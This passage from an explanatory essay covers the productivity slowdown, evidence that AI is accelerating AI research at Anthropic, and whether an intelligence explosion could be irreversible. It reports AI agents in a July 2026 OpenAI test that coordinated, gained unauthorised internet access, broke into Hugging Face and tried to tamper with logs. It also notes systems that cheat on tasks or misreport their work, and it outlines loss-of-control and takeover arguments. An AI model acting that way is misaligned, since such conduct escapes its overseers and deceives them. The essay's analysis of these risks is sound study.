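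Charles Jones is more concerned with the future supply of researchers. In most rich countries, women now have fewer than two children on average. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), he shows what happens in his research equation if the population, and with it the research workforce, keeps shrinking. Technology approaches a ceiling. If it is growing at a rate *g* when the workforce starts to shrink by *η* (eta) a year, the ceiling as a multiple of its starting level is

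(1 + *βg*/(*λη*))^(1/*β*)

Suppose technology is growing by 2% a year, the workforce shrinks by 1% a year, *λ* is 1 and *β* is 3, roughly the value that fits the American economy. The ceiling is then the cube root of 7, or about 1.9, times the starting level. Steady growth of 2% would reach that in 33 years. If *β* were 0.5, the ceiling would be four times the starting level. A shrinking workforce can't explain the slowdown of the 1970s, because research workforces have grown enormously since then, and countries such as China and India can still train many more scientists. But the model does suggest that slow growth could get worse.

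Dietrich Vollrath, of the University of Houston, is the least alarmed. In *Fully Grown* (2020), he studies why growth in US income per person fell from about 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century to 1% in the early twenty-first. He attributes about 0.8 percentage points of the fall to slower growth in the number and skills of workers relative to the population, largely because families became smaller and the population aged. He attributes about 0.2 points to the shift in spending from goods to services, where productivity rises more slowly, and most of the rest to workers moving less often between firms and places.

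Vollrath regards the largest of these causes as results of success. People had smaller families as they became richer and women gained more control over their lives, and they bought more services because goods had become cheaper. If he is right, slower growth is partly a result of people getting what they wanted, and a government that treated it as an emergency might be trying to fix something that isn't a problem.

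### The computers missing from the statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for years, yet output per hour was growing at about half its earlier rate. Economists came to call this the productivity paradox.

One explanation was that companies had to reorganise before they benefited from computers, as factories had with electricity. The hours spent redesigning procedures and training staff counted as work, but measured output hardly included the improved procedures, so productivity could fall before it rose. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Computers were also still a small part of the equipment businesses used.

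Growth then recovered. Output per hour rose by 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1995 and by 2.6% a year from 1996 to 2000, according to the Federal Reserve's *Change in Output per Hour, 1948-2007*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009) noted that people often credit heavy investment and better technology for the increase. Shops, wholesalers and banks made large gains, as did computer manufacturers, which supports the view that the benefits had been delayed.

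The recovery didn't last. Annual growth peaked at 4.3% in 2002 and averaged only 0.8% from 2011 to 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth*. The computer may be the best precedent for AI, and it partly supports both sides. Weak statistics in 1987 were a poor guide to the following decade, but the eventual gains added about one percentage point to annual growth for roughly ten years.

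The later slowdown revived another explanation, that official statistics miss much of what digital technology provides. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes Kurzweil calling the slowdown "one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade". He argues that output figures leave out the value of free products. Americans spend about two hours a day on social media, he points out, which brings in $36 billion of advertising revenue a year. He values those hours at what people could have earned instead and estimates the benefit to users at over $1 trillion.

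Even that sum would be too small. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated in 2017 that the slowdown since 2004 had cost the United States at least $3 trillion of output a year by 2015. He also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and no more in those that used digital technology most. Kurzweil's method also exaggerates the improvement, because people had free entertainment before the internet. Applied to 1970, the method would put a large value on the hours families spent watching television. Mismeasurement probably explains part of the slowdown, but not most of it.

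### Reasons to put the slowdown first

The simplest reason is that the slowdown has already happened. Statisticians have recorded decades of slow productivity growth in many countries, whereas nobody has observed a singularity. But the claim that growth will stay slow is a forecast, and such forecasts can be wrong, as Gordon's was.

The income lost to slow growth also increases every year. Over 50 years, growth of 1% a year multiplies income by 1.6, while 2% multiplies it by 2.7. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen calculated that if annual growth in the United States had been one percentage point lower from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans.

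An ageing population makes these losses harder to bear. In a country with three workers for every pensioner, where each pension equals 40% of the average wage, workers would pay 13% of their wages to fund pensions. If the ratio fell to two workers per pensioner over 30 years, they would pay 20%. Their take-home pay would still rise by 24% if wages grew by 1% a year, and by 67% if wages grew by 2%. Workers would probably accept the higher contributions more readily if their wages grew faster.

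Productivity growth helps less if workers receive a smaller share of it. The Tribune reports that wages and other compensation made up 53.0% of American business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Governments that pay for pensions by taxing wages may therefore collect less from a given rise in productivity. AI could also add to the cost of ageing. A writer in The Korea Times expects better treatment of chronic diseases such as diabetes to be among its earliest benefits, while progress on dementia lags. If so, people would live longer and more of them would need care.

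Finally, if growth slowed because ideas became harder to find, AI researchers would face harder problems too. Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimates imply that research effort has to double about three times for the level of technology to double once. In intelligence-explosion models, this means *r* is about one third, well below the threshold of 1 at which automated research accelerates.

But the same calculation for computer chips gives the opposite answer. In about four decades, chip density doubled roughly twenty times while research effort doubled just over four times, so *r* was close to 5. Research productivity fell sharply in both cases, so a fall doesn't show whether each doubling of effort produces more or less than one doubling of the technology. An economist can therefore accept all of Bloom and colleagues' findings and still expect an intelligence explosion. Even an *r*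 of one third doesn't rule out explosive economic growth in a fully automated economy, which could spend its extra output on more computers.

### Who makes the comparison

Few economists say outright that slow productivity growth matters more than a singularity. FAI comes closest, though its concern is government debt. It responds to the economist Arnold Kling, who suggested more than two decades ago that advanced AI might make the cost of American pensions and health care trivial. Kling thought the economy would outgrow these costs if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its level when he wrote. By FAI's figures, output per person is about 1.6 times its 2005 level, and that is probably an overestimate because the figures appear to mix dollars of different years.

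FAI concludes that it would be premature to risk a fiscal crisis in the hope that AI will pay for it. Kurzweil's defence of his forecasts weakens that hope, because if the benefits of technology mostly reach people as free services, they don't appear in taxable income and the government can't use them to fund hospital treatment. FAI also describes a future in which AI mainly improves entertainment. Research on young American men suggests that better video games led them to work less, so more absorbing leisure could reduce output while making people happier.

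At the Singularity Summit in 2009, the investor Peter Thiel listed several possible disasters, including killer robots and nuclear war, and said he worried most that the singularity would take too long to arrive. He ranked slow progress above the other dangers because he wanted the singularity to happen, not because he dismissed it.

Other writers leave readers to infer whether they think falling productivity growth matters more than a singularity. The Korea Times article calls hopes of an AI boom "an illusion, if not a delusion" and predicts that productivity growth will keep slowing because Britain and the United States invest too little in power grids, schools and business practices. But it also warns of AI-engineered pandemics and systems escaping human control. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a singularity as "still science fiction" and asks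 economists to study whether AI could make growth collapse, but he also asks them to work more on existential risk. He wrote before the recent advances in language models.

Gordon doubts that AI will transform growth, but that is a view about probability and doesn't commit him to ranking the slowdown above AI. Vollrath doesn't consider the slowdown much of a problem. Jones has done as much as anyone to document falling research productivity, but his work on risk supports the opposite ranking. In a 2025 paper, he argued that spending at least 1% of national output a year to reduce AI's existential risk could be justified, even if people placed no value on future generations.

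### A possible cure with larger stakes

AI might end the slowdown, so the two concerns may not compete. Jones's ceiling exists because there are fewer and fewer researchers, and AI systems that can do research would replace the missing people. These systems would be valuable even if they didn't start an intelligence explosion. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth. In an economy otherwise growing by 1% a year, that would multiply income by 2.1 over 50 years instead of 1.6.

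This makes the ranking less useful as a guide to policy. A government that cared only about productivity would want companies to develop and adopt AI quickly, while one that feared losing control of AI might want them to slow down. Even if slow growth is the bigger problem, using AI to fix it would still carry that risk. But better schools or faster permission for new power lines would raise productivity with little effect on the chance of a dangerous singularity, so governments can often pursue growth and safety together.

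Ranking the two by likelihood alone also ignores the size of the losses. If an economy's annual growth falls from 2% to 1%, its income over the next 50 years is on average about 21% lower than it would have been. A purely illustrative 5% chance that AI kills everyone at the start of that period has an expected cost of 5% of income. In dollars, the loss from the slowdown is about four times as large.

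Most people would still fear the 5% chance more. In the slow economy, people still end up 1.6 times as rich as they began, while those who die lose everything, including whatever their descendants would have had. An extra dollar also matters less to someone who is already well off, so comparing incomes overstates the harm from slow growth relative to death. Putting productivity first therefore makes sense only if a singularity is very unlikely, not just less likely than another decade of slow growth, or if nobody could prevent a dangerous one.

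### The recovery in 2025 and 2026

The American productivity slowdown may already be over. The Tribune reports that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1% over the year. These figures may be revised up, because three weeks later the government raised its estimate of economic growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

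Quarterly productivity figures are unreliable on their own, and figures for longer periods don't show growth speeding up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth in the whole business sector at 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. US productivity has recently grown faster than in the 2010s, but it grew no faster in 2025 and 2026, when AI was spreading, than in 2024.

The timing also makes it hard to credit AI with the whole recovery. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* dates the start of the solid gains to late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly two years later, people were using generative AI for at most 3.5% of their working hours. Something else must have caused most of the early improvement, though AI could be contributing more now.

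Economists do credit AI with raising output through investment. The American economist Dean Baker writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that the growth in investment is "almost entirely an AI story". He adds that rising share prices, also driven largely by AI, have encouraged people to spend more. Earlier in the year, ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised* reported that economists thought AI investment was raising output while hiring slowed, which together raise output per hour.

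Building data centres adds to output while construction lasts, even if the AI they run never helps people get more work done. But much of the spending goes abroad. If an American company buys $100 million of imported chips, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so the purchase adds nothing directly to American output. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) therefore describes AI's net contribution as more modest than the investment figures suggest. Baker thinks the boom is also drawing workers and materials away from other projects, and notes that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since early 2025.

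Evidence of gains from using AI is much weaker. Economists and policymakers "are hoping" the spending on AI will bring significant productivity gains, according to Reuters' report on the November 2026 release (Mutikani, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*). Total factor productivity barely grew over the year to the first quarter of 2026.

A singularity would eventually require much faster growth. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American economic growth since late 2020 and found that 5% annualised growth in a single quarter would be within the normal range, while 10% would be strong evidence that the old trend had ended, unless the economy was recovering from a crisis. The revised figure of 4.3% for the third quarter of 2026 is unremarkable by that standard. Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, in a forecast that FAI quoted in January 2026.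 The growth figures for 2027 should show whether he was right.

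## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, probably well before it changed any country's economic growth figures. Researchers can already check whether it has started by measuring AI's effect on the speed of AI research. They can't yet test most of the rest of the singularity argument, because nobody has built a fully automated laboratory or an economy where machines do every job.

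If AI hardly speeds up AI research, Good's feedback loop is still too weak to matter, and electricity remains a reasonable guide to the coming decades. The comparison with electricity starts to fail, as Narayanan acknowledges, if each advance in AI makes the next one come noticeably sooner. A one-time gain, such as a pace that doubled and then held steady, would fall between these two cases.

### The companies' own figures

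AI already does much of the everyday work at the leading companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also estimates that AI completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues, who collected these figures, also quote OpenAI and Google saying that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work.

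These numbers measure AI's share of the work, and research may speed up by much less. If programmers hand most of their coding to AI but still wait weeks for a training run to finish, progress may barely change.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). In a simple model, output is a geometric average of code and other work, weighted by the time each takes. If coding takes up a third of a researcher's time, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If it takes up a quarter, the gain is about 1.7. Kwa's result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI systems may just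 write longer programs. He notes that others at METR disagree.

Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. The 12-fold figure comes largely from informal polls on the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole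 company by the same factor.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and held about fifteen interviews. They also studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

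Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single number, the AECI, which is its version of an index that the research group Epoch AI publishes. METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

The writer Ramez Naam explains in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Epoch's index turns exponential improvement into a straight line. Among the models METR had tested, each gain of about five points went with a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time. If the line becomes 1.9 times as steep, capability doubles in a little over half the time it used to take, but growth is still exponential. Growth would be hyperbolic only if the line kept getting steeper.

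The estimate changes a good deal with the choice of data and method.

| Comparison | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same question with other analytical choices | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| Anthropic's figure in its documentation for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | – |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | – |
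| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3–3 |

METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic gave for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. These models changed the estimate only slightly, but they are still important. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

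The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. If Anthropic's scores just before October 2025 were too low, part of the later rise only corrects that error, and 1.9 is an overestimate. If other companies tune their models to the tests more heavily, Anthropic's scores are probably the better guide to real ability. Either way, one company's result doesn't show that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

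METR's overall judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, those with clear goals. Most of the project's staff agreed on a roughly twofold acceleration but still disagreed about how to read the evidence. They also listed reasons the estimate might be wrong. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Naam similarly thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. On the other hand, some of the growth rates METR examined had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in a model's real-world effects.

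### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic may have sped up because it hired more people or bought more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. Its researchers guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but call this very uncertain. They think other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

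The 80% is a share of the extra speed, so the twofold estimate doesn't mean that AI doubles the pace of research. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old rate and AI provides 80% of the increase, it would move at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). If AI provided only half the increase, the figure would be 1.3. Both figures would be somewhat higher if they included the help AI was already giving before October 2025.

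Most of the help comes from people using AI as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that systems working entirely on their own contribute much less, although there were signs that this would soon change. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

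According to Naam, who wrote after METR's report, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think much of the speed-up seems to come from spending and other resources rising faster. They don't settle how much AI contributed. Their explanation doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only one kind of spending as the cause. A company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and running its own AI systems. If Anthropic had to triple its total spending to double its progress, each unit of progress would cost 50% more than before. Someone would then have to keep supplying more money to maintain the pace.

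Money spent on running AI systems that do research is hard to classify. An accountant would count it as an extra input, but in the theory of an intelligence explosion it is how AI speeds up its own development. Unless researchers can separate this spending from the rest, higher spending and AI speeding up its own development overlap as explanations for faster progress.

### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

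Anthropic had given a lower figure in its August 2026 risk report, writing that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic estimated in that version that AI sped up its research by a factor of just under two, and thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

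Anthropic treats 2 as a threshold, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment. She thought Anthropic had already passed the level that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

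Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing material includes estimates of acceleration in training, the breakdown of progress between computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. An economist would need this information to choose between METR's explanation and that of Garicano and Imas.

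McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This argument is reasonable for detailed methods but less convincing for broad totals, such as how much Anthropic spends on experiments, because a rival could learn little from them about how to copy the results. Naam called the redactions "irresponsible" and contrasted them with the data that OpenAI has released.

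Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a commercial reason to want investors to think it was progressing quickly. METR's independence is some protection against that, and McCandlish was fairly cautious, writing that AI is speeding up the research but that it's hard to say by how much. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

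### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A twofold speed-up starts an intelligence explosion only if it leads to further speed-ups. If AI research were fully automated and the stock of computers stayed fixed, that would depend on whether *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on progress in three subfields of AI research. As with computer chips, the calculation compares doublings, so if software quality doubled six times while research effort doubled four times, *r* would be 1.5. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

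AI research isn't fully automated, so the present loop has to pass a harder test. Suppose that each time AI software doubles in quality, the effective amount of research rises by a fraction *θ* (theta) of a doubling. Under full automation *θ* is 1, and when AI gives no help it is 0. Putting this into the research equation shows that growth accelerates only if

*θr* > 1

Each doubling of software quality must increase effective research by at least 44% if *r* is 1.9, and by at least 78% if *r* is 1.2. AI could therefore make Anthropic much faster than it was in 2024 and still fall below the threshold, if the next doubling of quality brought only a small further gain.

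Several people who study this threshold think companies haven't reached it. About two months before METR's assessment, Chan and colleagues concluded in a paper that the productivity gains from automating AI research were still too small to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching the necessary level. In July, according to METR's *Notes*, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote about a new paper on whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. Neither discussion could include the unreleased models that METR examined in the autumn.

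METR found no important bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and it sees a substantial risk that better models will accelerate progress again. However, it didn't measure *θ*, and its researchers say they aren't confident in this conclusion. They changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information.

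### Why computing power could reverse the answer

Experiments in AI research need computing power as well as people. Companies have increased both at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Misjudging this can move an estimate of *r* from above 1 to below it.

In the earlier example, software quality doubled six times while research labour doubled four times. The computing power used for experiments might have doubled eight times over the same period. Crediting all the progress to labour gives an *r* of 1.5, which implies an explosion. But if labour and experiments matter equally, their combined input doubled six times (the average of four and eight), so quality doubled once for each doubling of combined input. If research were then automated while the supply of chips stayed fixed, each doubling of the number of researchers would raise the combined input by only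 half a doubling, so *r* would in effect be 0.5 and progress would slow down.

Better software might keep the loop going by reducing the computing power needed for a useful experiment. If each doubling of software quality also halved that requirement, the same chips could run twice as many experiments. The combined input would then double, and *r* would be 1 in this example, exactly at the threshold.

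This solution fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing power as the company's biggest training run, and the company sets aside as much computing power for tests as for that run. It can then run at most 100 informative tests, whether it employs a thousand researchers or a million automated ones. More efficient software would let the company train a better model with the same chips, but it wouldn't increase the number of tests.

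Automated researchers could make better use of those tests by choosing better ideas to try. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which ideas would succeed. If a better researcher finds ten useful ideas in 100 tests where an average one finds two, progress becomes five times as fast with the same computing power. This gain has a limit, though, because nobody can do better than choosing a useful idea every time.

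METR's finding that experiments aren't yet short of computing power applies to a company that is still buying chips rapidly. It doesn't show what would happen if the number of automated researchers grew a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Much of the case for imminent automation relies on a chart by METR, which measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations of recent trends in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

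Naam argues that such charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. In September 2026, and again in more detail in November, OpenAI published data on how often its AI systems succeeded at tasks its own researchers gave them. Google released a chart of similar data for a single period. Naam calculates that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times Google's.

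Part of that gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Tests also tend to use tidy problems that a computer can mark, whereas real research requests are often vague and depend on a lot of background knowledge.

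Whether the gap is closing matters more than its size. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, OpenAI's systems would reach today's estimate in 20 months, and Naam's objection would only push the forecast dates back. But he finds that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This is the strongest part of his case, although four months is a short period and OpenAI changed its method between the two releases.

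His figures are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. Suppose an AI system completes half of the hour-long tasks a researcher gives it. She spends five minutes per task giving instructions and checking the result, and does the failed tasks herself. She then averages 35 minutes per task instead of 60, so she works 1.7 times as fast.

Unreliable assistants can therefore speed up research while people remain in charge, but they are much less useful in a fully automated laboratory, where nobody would catch their failures. If a project had 20 steps and the system succeeded at each one 80% of the time, it would complete only about 1% of such projects without a mistake. Naam's data are therefore stronger evidence against the forecast that full automation is near than against METR's finding. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* concern only what might happen after full automation, not when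 it will arrive.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge similar weaknesses. They note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that take experienced researchers hours or days to solve.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

The simplest test is to repeat METR's assessment at the end of 2027. If Anthropic's index is still rising at about twice the old rate, AI will have given the company a large gain that didn't lead to further acceleration. If the rate has reached four or five times the old one without a matching rise in spending, the feedback loop is probably getting stronger.

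Measuring spending requires figures that companies keep secret. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and the AI systems that do research. With several years of this data, economists could estimate *r* without crediting researchers for progress that came from more chips. They could also check how much of Anthropic's acceleration remains after accounting for its higher spending.

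Companies could test how much computing power limits AI research by giving similar research teams different amounts of it and comparing how many useful improvements each team finds. They could also record how often results from small experiments hold up in the largest models. If small experiments remained reliable as models grew, computing power would be a weaker limit than it now appears.

Monthly data on real tasks, like OpenAI's, would show whether AI is becoming reliable enough to work without people. The data would be more useful if every company counted tasks the same way and reported how much human help each successful task needed. Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures.

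OpenAI has also proposed a common measure of progress called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Companies would calculate it right after a model's main training, so it wouldn't reflect any later training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but notes that scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens and on which text it uses. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Scores then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, which may be a sign of faster progress, but Toby Ord worries that this pattern comes from the way OpenAI measured perplexity.

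All these measures track work inside AI companies. In August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR instead examined public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security to see whether AI had made such discoveries more frequent. Counting discoveries is harder than scoring tests, and discoveries can lag behind improvements in the models. But a company can't raise the number of real discoveries just by training its models to do well on a test.

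## Would the change be irreversible?

However fast AI progresses, the result counts as a singularity only if society can't go back. A change can be irreversible in at least three senses. It may be physically impossible to undo, as human extinction would be. Whoever or whatever holds power may prevent people from undoing it, as when citizens want elections and the army stops them. Or people may be free to undo it but never choose to, because they would lose too much. For example, a country could legally shut down its electricity grid, but its hospitals and water pumps depend on it.

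Almost every useful technology eventually becomes too difficult to give up. If that were enough to make a change irreversible, the debate about a singularity would be mostly about speed. Most of the outcomes people fear are ones that are physically impossible to undo or that someone in power would stop others from undoing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two other permanent outcomes. After an irreversible collapse, some people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. After permanent disempowerment, people may even prosper, but they have lost their influence over the future and every realistic way of regaining it.

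### Speed and permanence

The speed of a change does not determine whether it can be reversed. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and offices for billions of people within weeks, and most had reopened two years later. Farming, by contrast, took thousands of years to spread, but by 1000 BC there were far more people than hunting and gathering could feed, so going back would have meant mass starvation.

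Speed still matters, because faster change leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. An economy growing by 2% a year becomes 8% larger in the four years between two elections. At 30% a year, it nearly triples. Voters who regretted an early decision would then have to change an economy in which almost two thirds of output was new.

Chan and colleagues see three risks to society in an intelligence explosion. The first is that AI could speed up some threats more than the defences against them. For example, it might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, so defenders would have a better chance of keeping up.

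Their other two risks are that people lose control of AI systems and that checks on power break down. They call all three uncertain, for several reasons. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses people at everything, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still slow it down. AI could also speed up safety research. And checks on power might survive if many countries and companies had similar systems, or if AI helped defenders more than attackers.

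### Losing control of AI systems

The argument for a permanent loss of control has four steps:

1. Companies build AI systems that are better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them.
3. They evade their overseers.
4. People can't regain control afterwards.

This can happen even if a system isn't conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that more resources and continued operation can help a system achieve many different goals, so it may seek them even if it doesn't value them in themselves. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI would seek power.

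An incident in July 2026 supports the second and third steps on a small scale. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 AI agents computer-security tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. But OpenAI contained them, and investigators later reconstructed what had happened, so the incident does not directly support the fourth step.

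Irreversibility is the hardest step to establish, especially for extinction. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail. Permanent disempowerment requires less, because the AI systems would only have to stop people from taking back control. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, expects that systems produced by an intelligence explosion could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The magazine adds that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested.

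A sceptic might expect people to learn from smaller failures first, as they did with aircraft. The sceptic has the better case if AI improves at a steady pace, because companies then have much more time to learn from each failure. If progress accelerates sharply, the objections are strong. Ord argues that in an explosion, each new model could be such a large jump that society would have no chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability, and that a single AI system with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer did the research would lose the expertise to spot problems.

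### A small group in permanent power

AI systems that always obeyed people could be dangerous too. A company, a government or a faction within either might use them to take power, so better methods of controlling AI wouldn't remove this risk.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to run their police and armies. Those people can refuse orders, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. If AI did their work, a ruler would need far fewer willing helpers. AI surveillance might also let the police stop protests before they began.

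Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly "out-think and out-execute" everyone else. A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in computer warfare. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to win over key officials. Fear of such a lead could also push rivals to attack first.

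The argument is weakest in assuming that one group would have a large enough lead for long enough. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that AI models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. With a lead that short, opponents would soon have similar systems to defend themselves.

A lead of a given length matters more when progress is faster. If AI progress became ten times as fast, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months do now. Ord thinks this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The leading group would still have to turn better software into physical power, and building factories and weapons takes time. Taking over one country might be much easier than taking over the world, because the group could use the weapons of an army that joined it and wouldn't have to defeat foreign states with nuclear arsenals.

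Taking power is also easier than keeping it forever. Dictators die, their allies quarrel, and neighbouring countries intervene. A permanent regime would need some way to enforce its rules long after its founders were gone.

### Institutions that AI keeps in place

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how AI might cause lock-in, meaning that some important feature of society stays fixed for a very long time. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years or more.

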